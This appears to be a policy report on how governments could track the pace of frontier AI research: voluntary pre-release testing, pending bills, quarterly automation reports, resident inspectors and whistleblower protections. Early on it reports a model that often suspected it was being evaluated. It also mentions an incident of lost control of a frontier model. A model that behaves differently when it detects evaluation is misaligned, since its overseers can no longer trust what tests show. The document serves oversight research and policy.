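Ordinary customers can't switch off those filters, so the institute evidently had deeper access. It also kept that access after embarrassing two of the companies it depends on. Later in the year it tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before release and published its finding that the model often suspected it was being evaluated. This is fairly good evidence that voluntary access can continue after unflattering findings are published, at least with a company that wants a reputation for openness. The need to keep companies cooperating therefore can't fully explain CAISSI's silence.

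The institute's published tests measure how models behave. They don't show how the laboratories that give it access divide their compute or how much of their research AI performs, so they are more useful for judging how dangerous the models are than how fast the laboratories are progressing.

### Why companies cooperate, and when they might stop

Speed is the best argument for voluntary access. Companies accepted the Trump administration's framework 63 days after the June order, while the Biden administration had nearly 15 months to turn its reporting order into a permanent rule and never finished. The tests in a voluntary scheme can also be changed within weeks, whereas the fixed compute thresholds in the state laws are already going out of date.

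Cooperation also gives the government expertise it lacks. The companies know how to run their own models, which results look odd and which tests are no longer informative. At the meeting on 3 December, the Force and the companies discussed recent discoveries in cryptography by AI companies and repeated the government's assessment that these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". An official responsible for bank security needs such judgements quickly, and would have trouble reaching them without the people who made the discoveries. According to discussion at Toner and colleagues' workshop, companies share such information more freely when lawyers are not involved.

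The argument from trust is weaker, at least in Washington. In March, after Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for "all lawful uses", the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can make a company lose defence work. Emil Michael announced that the Pentagon was not negotiating with Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). He had already called Dario Amodei "a liar [with] a God-complex", according to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*. Michael is now building the system through which Anthropic is supposed to report its mistakes. A company in that position will probably report what it must and volunteer little else. A statute could help by obliging companies to provide information and limiting what officials may do with it.

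Companies also decide how far voluntary access extends. A laboratory can decline a review, and one that never signed the accord has made no commitment under it. The 30 days in the June order are counted back from a planned release, so a model that a company never plans to release may never come up for review. Mills reported that some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI already want to keep future frontier models for internal use. If their companies agree, the government could lose access to the strongest models without any company breaking its commitments.

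Officials also have less leverage when a company uses its best model only for research. They could stop Anthropic's products in June because Anthropic wanted to sell them. With a research-only model, there would be no launch to delay, though the company might still worry about its government contracts and other products.

Some of the companies want public bodies to do more. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to strengthen the institutions that evaluate models before release. That is easy to support in general terms, and OpenAI may expect a federal scheme to be milder than a series of state ones. But one expert told Axios that the laboratories gain from exaggerating what their models can do, and a government with its own testers depends less on the laboratories' claims. Several bills before Congress would give the federal government firmer powers.

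### Why testing finished models doesn't measure pace

Even if every company cooperated fully, a review before release would reveal little about how fast research is moving. Officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch-ready as possible rather than early checkpoints, which are copies saved partway through training. That is sensible for safety testing, because customers will use the finished version, but it means officials learn about progress late.

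Suppose a laboratory's staff start using a model in January and use it to build a better one by April. The company submits the first model for review in May and releases it in June. Officials testing that model would measure what the laboratory could do in January and would learn nothing about the April model. A rival that submitted an equally good model in May, but had no successor ready, would look just as advanced.

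To calculate how fast a laboratory is progressing, officials also need at least two measurements and the time between them. They could compare each company's successive submissions, but release dates depend on marketing and safety problems as well as research. If a laboratory became more careful and released models half as often, its research would look slower even if nothing else had changed.

A few extra facts with each submission would make the comparison much better. The most important is the date when most staff could first use the model, which METR obtained from Anthropic and found especially useful. Officials could also ask how much compute the training took and how the best internal model scores on the same tests. The June order already lets developers approach the government about models still in development, so officials could ask for all this without a new law. A company could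 refuse, but officials would then learn which of the six companies was least willing to be measured.

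## Proposals for inspectors and compulsory progress reports

By early December 2026 members of Congress had written several bills that would turn such requests into legal duties, but none had passed. The bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress that Democrats control. The texts will probably change, but the current versions differ on what officials should see, how often, and who should check it.

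### The bills in Congress

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, announced an outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) and released a draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft under which government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test each model before the company released it or used it internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Because the evaluators would test each model before staff could use it, they would also learn when it became available internally, information that METR found very useful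 at Anthropic.

The draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, and require companies to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the centre could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

A limit on how fast models improve would be hard to enforce with today's measurements. Suppose CAISI told Anthropic to improve its models no more than 1.5 times as fast as it did before October 2025. METR's estimates of the actual pace ran from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on its assumptions, so the company and the government could disagree over the same test scores about whether Anthropic had broken the law. A limit on compute would be much easier to check, but a company could still improve its models faster by using its compute more efficiently.

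Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. In September, his *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions. Under the bill, private independent verification organisations would do the testing instead of government staff. Licensing gives officials a lot of leverage, because a company can't sell an advanced model until they are satisfied. But it does little about a model that the company never intends to release.

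Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act also relies on private verifiers, and its revised version sets no binding federal safety standards. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the original with her in July but has not formally joined the revision. Under the July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a "large" developer is one that has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It would have to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it follows the framework. For "very large" developers, with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a licensed verifier would also judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

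Verifiers would report to the government at least twice a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece supporting the plan. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation for each day it continues. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, however long it lasts.

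The July text would also have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because it counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt. California and New York require death or injury. But like the state laws, the July text would exempt a laboratory with no sales from the main duties, no matter how much it spent on research.

A smaller bill comes closest to tracking how fast research is moving. The Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* describes the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which Whitesides, a Democrat, wrote with the Republican Pat Harrigan. CAISI would monitor how well AI systems do AI research on their own and test for this ability before a model's release. It could also ask companies for their internal figures on AI-led research, including estimates of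 how much work no person had reviewed and the methods behind those estimates. But it could request these figures only under voluntary testing agreements, so a company could apparently avoid the questions by not signing one.

| Bill | What the government would see | How often | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Test results for internal and released models | Before each deployment | Government evaluators inside the company |
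| MONITOR Act | Test results for models awaiting release | Before each release | Private verifiers |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Frameworks, audits and incidents | Yearly audits, verifier reports twice a year | Private auditors and verifiers |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Figures on AI-led research | On request | CAISI |

An older U.S. Senate bill, Republican Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would instead set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy. It would cover automated AI development. The department already guards nuclear secrets, so it may be better prepared than Commerce to protect a laboratory's secrets.

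Dario Amodei's November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* combines several of these ideas. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He also proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If a laboratory produced such a model every four months, a 90-day wait would leave its researchers about a month to use each one before the next arrived. To enforce the wait, an official would need to know when the model was finished, how much stronger it was and which staff had been using it. The evaluators inside the laboratory would have to supply most of this information.

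Amodei opposes a general pause. There are reasons to wait for the bill text before judging how strict his plan would be. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might even make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now.

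### Quarterly reports on research automation

To measure pace, officials most need the same set of figures at regular intervals, and none of these bills clearly provides that. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the group that criticised the White House's secret rulebook, has designed a system that would. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* adapts the rules for publicly listed companies, which file quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and must also report certain important events within four business days.

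Under ARI's plan, each covered developer would file a confidential report every quarter on the automation of its AI research. If it discovered a material change between reports, it would have four business days to tell the government. The plan would cover any company that had trained or begun to train a model using at least 10^26 operations and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It sets no revenue threshold, so a laboratory that met these conditions but sold nothing would still have to report.

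The law would set four broad categories of disclosure and leave the exact measurements to the regulator, which could revise them as research methods changed. Companies would mainly report figures that an outsider can audit, such as the share of compute that goes to autonomous work in each category. Their own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's work the AI did, would only supplement these figures.

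ARI would also have companies state in each report what share of the AI's output a person reviewed, and whether that person had the time, information and power to stop a mistake before it reached the rest of the research.

A company would have to keep the underlying records and would face penalties for destroying them or knowingly making false statements. It could correct honest mistakes without penalty, and the government could never punish it for a truthful disclosure alone. These protections would reduce the incentive to report low numbers but not remove it, since an alarming report could still lead to an inspection or tighter reporting duties.

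The weakest part of the design is the word "material", which ARI doesn't define with a number. A company under pressure to launch a product would interpret it in its own favor. The regulator could fix this by defining a trigger, such as a rise of five percentage points within a month in the share of compute that agents use for research. The four days also start only when the company discovers the change, so the regulator should specify how often a company has to check for changes.

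### Checking an imagined report

An imaginary laboratory's report for the third quarter of 2027 might look like this.

| Entry | Previous quarter | This quarter | What an inspector could check it against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average compute in use (H100-equivalents) | 500,000 | 600,000 | Cloud invoices and electricity records |
| Share used by AI agents doing research | 10% | 18% | Job-scheduling logs |
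| Research staff | 2,000 | 2,050 | Payroll |
| Code changes made by agents | 400,000 | 1,000,000 | Code repository |
| Share of those changes a person examined | 70% | 40% | Review logs and payroll |
| Date most staff got the newest model | None | 9 August | Account permissions |
| Research work done by agents (equivalent human hours) | 3 million | 8 million | No independent record |

The inspector could start by checking the total compute. There are 2,208 hours in the quarter, so 600,000 chips running throughout would give about 1.32 billion chip-hours. If the cloud companies had billed for 1.6 billion, the laboratory would have to explain the equivalent of about 125,000 missing chips, some of which might have been idle or broken.

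Invoices wouldn't show what the chips were doing, so the inspector would need the scheduling logs to work out the agents' share of computing. A company could make that share look smaller by labelling some of the agents' research as product testing. To check, the inspector could draw 400 jobs at random, with larger jobs proportionally more likely to be selected, and find out who ordered each one and why. If the true share were 18%, the sample's estimate would usually be within four percentage points of it. That is accurate enough to expose a company that had hidden half of its agents' work, but not one that had understated the share by a point or two.

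The staff and compute figures are more informative together. Over the summer, the agents' compute rose from 50,000 to 108,000 H100-equivalents while the number of researchers hardly changed, so the ratio rose from 25 H100-equivalents per researcher to about 53. The laboratory is clearly giving much more of its research to AI, but staff numbers alone would not show this change.

Inspectors could also use payroll records to check the review figure. Suppose 400 engineers were responsible for reviewing the agents' code. The company says people examined 40% of a million changes, or 1,000 per engineer, which is about 16 every working day. If a careful review takes half an hour, that would take eight hours a day and leave no time for other work. If the logs show that engineers typically kept each change open for 90 seconds, most of these were not real reviews.

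The last entry is the most interesting but the least reliable. About 2,000 researchers work roughly a million hours in a quarter, so the laboratory is estimating that its agents did eight times as much work as its staff. No log records how long a person would have needed to do the agents' tasks. An inspector could have outside experts estimate this for a sample of tasks, but they would also be guessing. Some of the agents' work may also have been useless.

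The early notice could arrive almost three months before the quarterly report. If the company found on Monday 9 August that the new model had caused a material change in automation, its notice would be due by Friday 13 August. The SEC gives large companies 40 days after the end of a quarter to file their reports. With the same deadline, this laboratory's quarterly report could arrive as late as 9 November.

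### Lessons from reactors and banks

ARI proposes that an oversight team, modelled on the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision of the largest banks, read these reports and carry out the checks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. Its rules entitle them to immediate access on the same terms as regular plant employees, and forbid the operator to warn staff that an inspector has arrived. Anthropic gives METR "employee-like access", but it does so by choice and could withdraw that access, unlike a nuclear operator.

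Inspectors with full access can still miss serious damage. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have found or prevented the damage. NRC inspectors had known of warning signs, including acid deposits and clogged filters, but had not understood them.

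Bank supervisors have also failed to act on problems they had already found. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve said in its own review, published the next month, that supervisors had not grasped how vulnerable the bank was and had not made it fix the problems quickly enough.

JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on derivatives trades in 2012, although its main federal supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, had about 65 examiners at the bank. A Senate investigation found that early that year the bank had left the trading unit's results out of its regular reports, and that the examiners had not followed up. A rule requiring examiners to call the bank the same day they found an entry missing would probably have helped more than additional examiners.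 This is a good reason to combine resident inspectors at AI laboratories with a fixed quarterly form. The form would make omissions obvious, and the inspectors could find out the reason for them.

Inspectors who spend every day with a company may also start to adopt its point of view. In 2009 the New York Fed had David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, study why its supervisors had missed the problems that led to the financial crisis. He found that they deferred too much to the banks, and one person he interviewed reported seeing regulatory capture set in within three weeks.

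The NRC has tried to prevent this by limiting residents to about seven years at one plant. That would be far too long in AI, since GPT-3 did not exist seven years ago. ARI proposes regular rotation and limits on moves between the inspectorate and the companies, but doesn't say how long postings or limits should last. One or two years per laboratory seems sensible, though the government would lose some knowledge of how a laboratory works each time an inspector moved. Strict limits on later jobs would also deter some of the best candidates, who could earn several times as much at the companies they would be inspecting.

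Placing ten resident inspectors at each of five laboratories would cost $20 million a year, at $400,000 per inspector. That is twice CAISI's budget, not counting computers. But Congress has considered much larger sums. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), the Great American AI Act, a draft that led to the FRONTIER Act, would have given CAISI $100 million a year. The companies could also pay, as nuclear operators do. The NRC charges an annual fee of roughly $5 million per operating reactor, and the fee helps fund its wider work as well as inspections.

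### Public inspectors or private verifiers

Compulsory outside checks have broad support, but there is much less agreement about who should carry them out. On 16 September, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, wrote to Senate leaders that audits must be mandatory and independent. A day earlier, OpenAI had endorsed the FRONTIER Act's audits, its first support for a federal mandate of this kind, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

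The Washington Examiner piece argues for private verifiers because nobody yet knows how to show that a model is safe, and the science will need constant revision. Competing firms may well invent better tests than one agency would. The case for private verifiers is weaker for progress reports, because comparing invoices with logs is ordinary audit work and officials need every laboratory to use the same definitions.

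The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's own proposals, argues that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry built from scratch. It also warns that mandatory government review is effective only if the agency has enough staff and tools to keep pace with each release.

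ARI would start with government inspectors and bring in private ones only where enough competent firms existed. At first a developer would choose one private verifier for each kind of risk, to work alongside the government. Later the developer and the government would each choose a private verifier. Developers' fees would go through a public fund, no verifier could depend too heavily on one client, and a marked disagreement between two assessments would lead to a review. The July FRONTIER text would have the GAO check auditors' independence every year, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

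These protections are sensible, but the government should handle the progress reports itself. A private verifier working for several laboratories would know how each one divided its compute, and each laboratory would pay a great deal to know that about the others.

### Secrets and competitors

Companies will object that any such report could leak, and the government's record gives them some reason to worry. In 2015 the government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office. A register showing how every leading laboratory divided its compute would be an obvious target for foreign spies.

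The best protection against leaks is to collect less information. Nothing in the imagined report would let a thief copy a model, and the sensitive logs could stay on the company's computers, where inspectors would read them. ARI would exempt trade secrets from freedom-of-information requests and publish only industry totals and short summaries about safety. Companies would also have a legal remedy, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that the government may owe compensation if it reveals trade secrets it had promised to protect. Compensation wouldn't make the information secret again, but the possibility of having to pay it gives agencies a reason to be careful.

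Another complaint is that the largest companies want these rules because smaller rivals can't afford to follow them. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The complaint isn't very convincing for quarterly reports, because a company that spends $100 million a year on training can afford a few people to fill in a form, and smaller companies wouldn't have to file one. It is much more convincing for licensing. If the approval office is short of staff, a newcomer could wait months for a decision while an established company with officials already on site gets one quickly.

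### Political and constitutional limits

A regulator that could stop a model could also punish a company for political reasons, which doesn't seem far-fetched after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the July text would let the commerce secretary appoint the new under secretary in charge without Senate confirmation. The department's other under secretaries need confirmation, and requiring it here too would be an easy improvement.

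Under ARI's proposal, an emergency order to halt development or use would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of severe harm that was present or imminent. This is far better than the unpublished criteria officials use now. But once the government applied, the order would stay in force until the court ruled or a fixed period ran out. If that period were long, an official with a weak case could still ruin a product launch.

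The Constitution also limits what inspectors can do. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace-safety inspectors need a warrant if an employer refuses to let them in, though they can get one without suspecting a particular offence. The Court makes an exception for closely regulated industries, but in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) it counted only four: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running a car junkyard. It would be hard to bring AI development under this exception.

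Congress could instead create a quick procedure for warrants, or make access a condition of a licence, which would suit the MONITOR Act. Under *Patel*, a company should normally have a chance to challenge a demand for records before being penalised for refusing. These rules would slow disputes but needn't prevent inspections.

Compelled speech is a narrower problem, because companies routinely have to give regulators plain facts, as they do in tax returns. Courts are more suspicious when a law makes a company state an opinion. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably could not require social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech and other disputed categories of content. A laboratory might make a similar argument against having to publish its view of whether AI will escape human control, but that argument would be hard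 to make against having to report a confidential count of chip-hours.

### The 18-month delay

Delay may be the most serious problem with the SAFE AI Act. Hashim and colleagues report that the commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but that most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, which would be very quick, those measures would start in September 2028, six months after Sam Altman's target date for OpenAI to have an automated AI researcher. Until then, the secretary could order a company to stop but might not get the reports that show when an order is needed.

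The government reasonably needs some time to hire evaluators, write standards and let companies prepare to comply. But the July FRONTIER text allowed only 180 days to write its main rules and a year before the first frameworks and audits. Quarterly reports could begin even sooner, because laboratories already track most of the figures and cloud companies already send them invoices. Congress could require a rough first report within 90 days and have inspectors check it once they start work.

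## Employees as a source of information

Thousands of employees already work in AI laboratories, which government evaluators may not enter for years. Some of these employees know things that a quarterly form would not capture.

Employees can tell inspectors about decisions that a laboratory's records may not explain. Suppose a laboratory runs a hacking test on a new model five times, each time with slightly different software around the model. The fifth run gives by far the strongest result, but the team decides it was a fluke and reports the other four. Every reported figure matches the logs. The fifth run may still be in the records, but an inspector would have to know to look for it, and only the people who made the decision may remember why they dropped it. Employees could also tell the inspector if a manager had cut the testing from three weeks to four days to meet a launch date.

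Employees also hear what their leaders privately expect. A chief executive might tell Congress that automated research is years away while telling staff to plan for it by spring, or might promise investors an early date that nobody at the company believes.

Former OpenAI staff have described pressure on what the company publishes. In August, Fortune (2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher, believed OpenAI was "fairly close" to human-level AI and not ready for it. He described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research on the risks, and said that communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was fit to publish. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's work on preparing for human-level AI, left two months later and complained of tightening limits on his published research, according to Fortune (2024).

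### Warnings in public

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was resigning from Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", and that some people working on AI believe it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. The Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Within days Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk said that AI development needed to slow down.

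The posts were weak evidence of how fast AI was progressing, because Coxon said that progress was not slowing but gave no figure that anyone could check. In October he told the New York City Council that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI. The council had no easy way to decide between his testimony and that of staff from four AI companies, who told the same hearing that their employers were intensely focused on safety, as *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) reported.

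In 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Platformer complained in *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* that they offered few details, which the agreements may partly explain. Employees who can't safely give details in public need an official to give them to. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) reports that Julie Menin, speaker of the New York City Council, invited employees to come forward confidentially. State and federal agencies are better placed to follow up, however.

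### Reporting under California's law

SB 53, California's frontier AI law, protects "covered employees", which it defines as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This definition includes safety researchers but probably leaves out most of the engineers who train models and assign chips, even though they know the most about how fast the lab is progressing. These engineers would have to rely on an older California law that protects any employee who reports a violation of the law to the government.

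The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53's transparency rules or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, as narrowly defined in the law. According to the text reprinted by Counsel Stack, the employee can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. The list doesn't include journalists, METR, or the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives the companies' summaries on internal use.

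The company may not punish the employee for such a report or use a contract to prevent one. This applies to every frontier developer, even one with no sales. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company has to update the employee every month on its investigation and send summaries to its officers and directors every quarter (Greenberg Traurig, 2025). An officer whom the employee has accused doesn't get the summary (Tech Policy Press).

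An employee who suffers retaliation for making a report can sue, and the company pays the legal fees if the employee wins. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

The Attorney General can use an employee's report to open an investigation, and may also pass it to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. The law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that officials must consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety before sharing incident reports, and the same rule applies to employees' reports. In practice, employees' reports may be most useful for helping the state write more specific subpoenas. OpenAI gave little in answer to California's broad questions about the Hugging Face attack, but it would find it harder to withhold information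 if the state asked for a particular log from a particular day.

### The federal bill and the European channel

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. According to Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, the bill would protect employees who report in good faith, even if they couldn't prove that anyone had broken the law. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists 22 groups that back the bill. But LegisLetter's guide to the bill, *S. 1792*, showed it still in its first committee in June 2026, and like the other bills, it will lapse in January.

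In November 2025, the European Union's AI Office opened an online channel where people can anonymously report suspected breaches of the AI Act and answer follow-up questions. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has protected people who report such breaches.

| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Bill in committee | In force |
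| People it protects | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors | Current and former workers, contractors, shareholders and job applicants |
| What they may report | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of federal law, failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or security too weak to prevent theft | A breach of the AI Act |
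| Who may receive it | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, internal investigators | Congress, Justice Department, managers | Employer or authorities, and the public as a last resort |
| Main remedy | Court order and legal fees | Reinstatement and double back pay | Remedies in national courts, where the employer must justify the dismissal |

The European rules are the most generous on paper, protecting even someone who goes to the press after the authorities have failed to act in time. But most frontier AI researchers work in the United States. An engineer in San Francisco could use the European reporting channel but would have trouble enforcing European employment protection against an American employer.

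AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, wants to extend the federal bill to anyone with access to an AI system under a written agreement. That would probably cover METR's staff at Anthropic. The group also wants fines for retaliation, because under the current text a company would pay only what it owed the whistleblower.

### When the news is only that progress is fast

An engineer might learn that AI agents went from leading a quarter of the laboratory's research to leading most of it in three months, and that the company has told nobody. It is hard to find a law that this would break. The engineer may think the change is dangerous, but legal protection for reporting it would require connecting it to a specific danger of mass casualties or enormous damage. The company's lawyers would call the change a gain in productivity. The federal bill uses a similar test of danger, and its security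 provision deals with theft, so it wouldn't clearly protect the engineer either. The EU's AI Act doesn't require companies to report how much of their research is automated.

A company can narrow what its employees may safely report by promising less in its published framework. If Anthropic crossed its own threshold for the pace of progress and then failed to do what its framework required, it would violate SB 53, and a covered employee could report it. At a company whose framework doesn't mention speed, an employee with the same information might have no protection.

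Trade-secret law has the same gap. Since 2016 a federal statute has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret to an official in confidence, but only if they do it to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

Securities law may offer another route, now that Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing to sell shares to the public. In its filing, Anthropic described its acceleration threshold as not yet met. An employee who knew the company had met it months earlier could report a possible misstatement to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. This works only if the company has said something misleading, and keeping quiet about the speed of its progress will often be legal.

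IFP wants Congress to include whistleblower protection in a law on the transparency of automated research. The quarterly reports that ARI proposes would close much of the gap in protection, because a false figure would then be a violation that an employee could report. Congress could also protect any confidential disclosure to a named agency about the subjects of those reports, whether or not it revealed a danger. Companies would reasonably worry about letting unhappy employees hand over secrets, so the protection should cover only disclosures to that agency about those subjects.

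### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the Hugging Face attack, and Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of it. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager.

OpenAI called it a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company also described a pattern of misconduct to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, but gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or the attack.

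The three replied on 8 October with a four-page letter and separate posts. Korbak said OpenAI had told him verbally, but not in writing, that it fired him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models monitorable. The letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests.

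They also denied being the source of a September article in The Information about how well OpenAI could monitor its latest Astra model.

Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak might have told METR something that OpenAI's rules forbade while honestly doing his job, and OpenAI might have enforced a real rule more harshly because the subject was embarrassing. Nobody can settle this without the investigation file and the messages to METR.

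The dismissals could still make other employees more cautious, whichever account is right. METR's assessment of Anthropic relied partly on staff interviews, and people who fear for their jobs will say less. The three researchers also feared that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify ending METR's work or limiting what auditors could see. Companies could reduce the problem by agreeing in writing, before an assessment begins, what their staff may tell the assessor. SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to METR, but legislators could add qualified assessors to the recipients the law covers.

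### How much to trust an insider

Most employees see only their own team's work. A programmer whose AI agents have just become much better may conclude that the whole company has sped up, while a colleague waiting for chips may think nothing has changed. People can also misjudge their own speed, as the programmers in METR's 2025 trial did.

Employees' financial interests also complicate their testimony. An employee with shares gains if investors believe that progress is fast, especially just before a public offering. A warning that might bring regulation is more credible because it could cost the same employee money, though a sincere employee can still be wrong. Brundage left OpenAI partly because warnings about AI are "often dismissed as hype when they come from industry". Leaving removes only some of that suspicion, since former employees may still have shares and friends at the company.

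Shared expectations are harder to correct for. If colleagues read the same forecasts and eat lunch together, their mistakes will resemble one another. For *n* people whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, the number of independent opinions they are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, a hundred employees provide only about as much information as three independent observers. The 1,300 signatures on the July letter are therefore much weaker evidence about the pace of AI than 1,300 independent judgments would be. Asking more employees adds little information. Asking each one about events they saw themselves helps more, because errors about those events are less likely to be shared.

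Volunteers create another bias, because someone who thinks progress is ordinary has little reason to resign in public or call a regulator.

### Interviews and surveys by a regulator

A regulator could avoid that bias by choosing the employees itself. It would take the staff list from payroll, draw a random sample from each kind of team, and interview those people in private every quarter, without a manager or company lawyer present. If fifty people have interviews, the company can't easily tell which one mentioned the missing test. The questions should concern the employee's own team in the past month:

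- How often did someone reject an AI agent's choice of experiment?
- Did a test produce a result that the team left out of its report?
- Did anyone ask for a test to be shortened or repeated for a reason that wasn't technical?
- What date did managers tell the team to plan for?

The interviewer could then check the answers against the logs. The form should also include each employee's shareholdings, so that analysts can see whether people with more shares describe faster progress.

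Some questions are too risky to answer even in private. In a technique called randomised response, each person secretly flips a coin, answers "yes" on heads, and tells the truth on tails. No single "yes" then incriminates anyone. If a share *y* of the answers are "yes", the estimated true share is

$$p = 2y - 1$$

If 60% of 400 employees say "yes" when asked whether they know of an unreported result, the estimate is that 20% know of one, give or take about ten percentage points. That is imprecise, but enough to justify a closer look. It wouldn't prove that there were many hidden results, since those eighty employees could all know about the same one.

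Other industries have used parts of this approach. American workplace-safety inspectors have had the power to question employees in private since 1970. NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and other aviation workers since 1976, and has received more than two million. It removes the names, and the aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. These reports can reveal hazards but can't show how common those hazards are, because people choose whether to report.

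Evidence from corporate fraud also suggests that employees notice things that officials miss. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. Fraud is easier to report than fast AI progress, because an employee usually knows that fraud is wrong and which agency to call.

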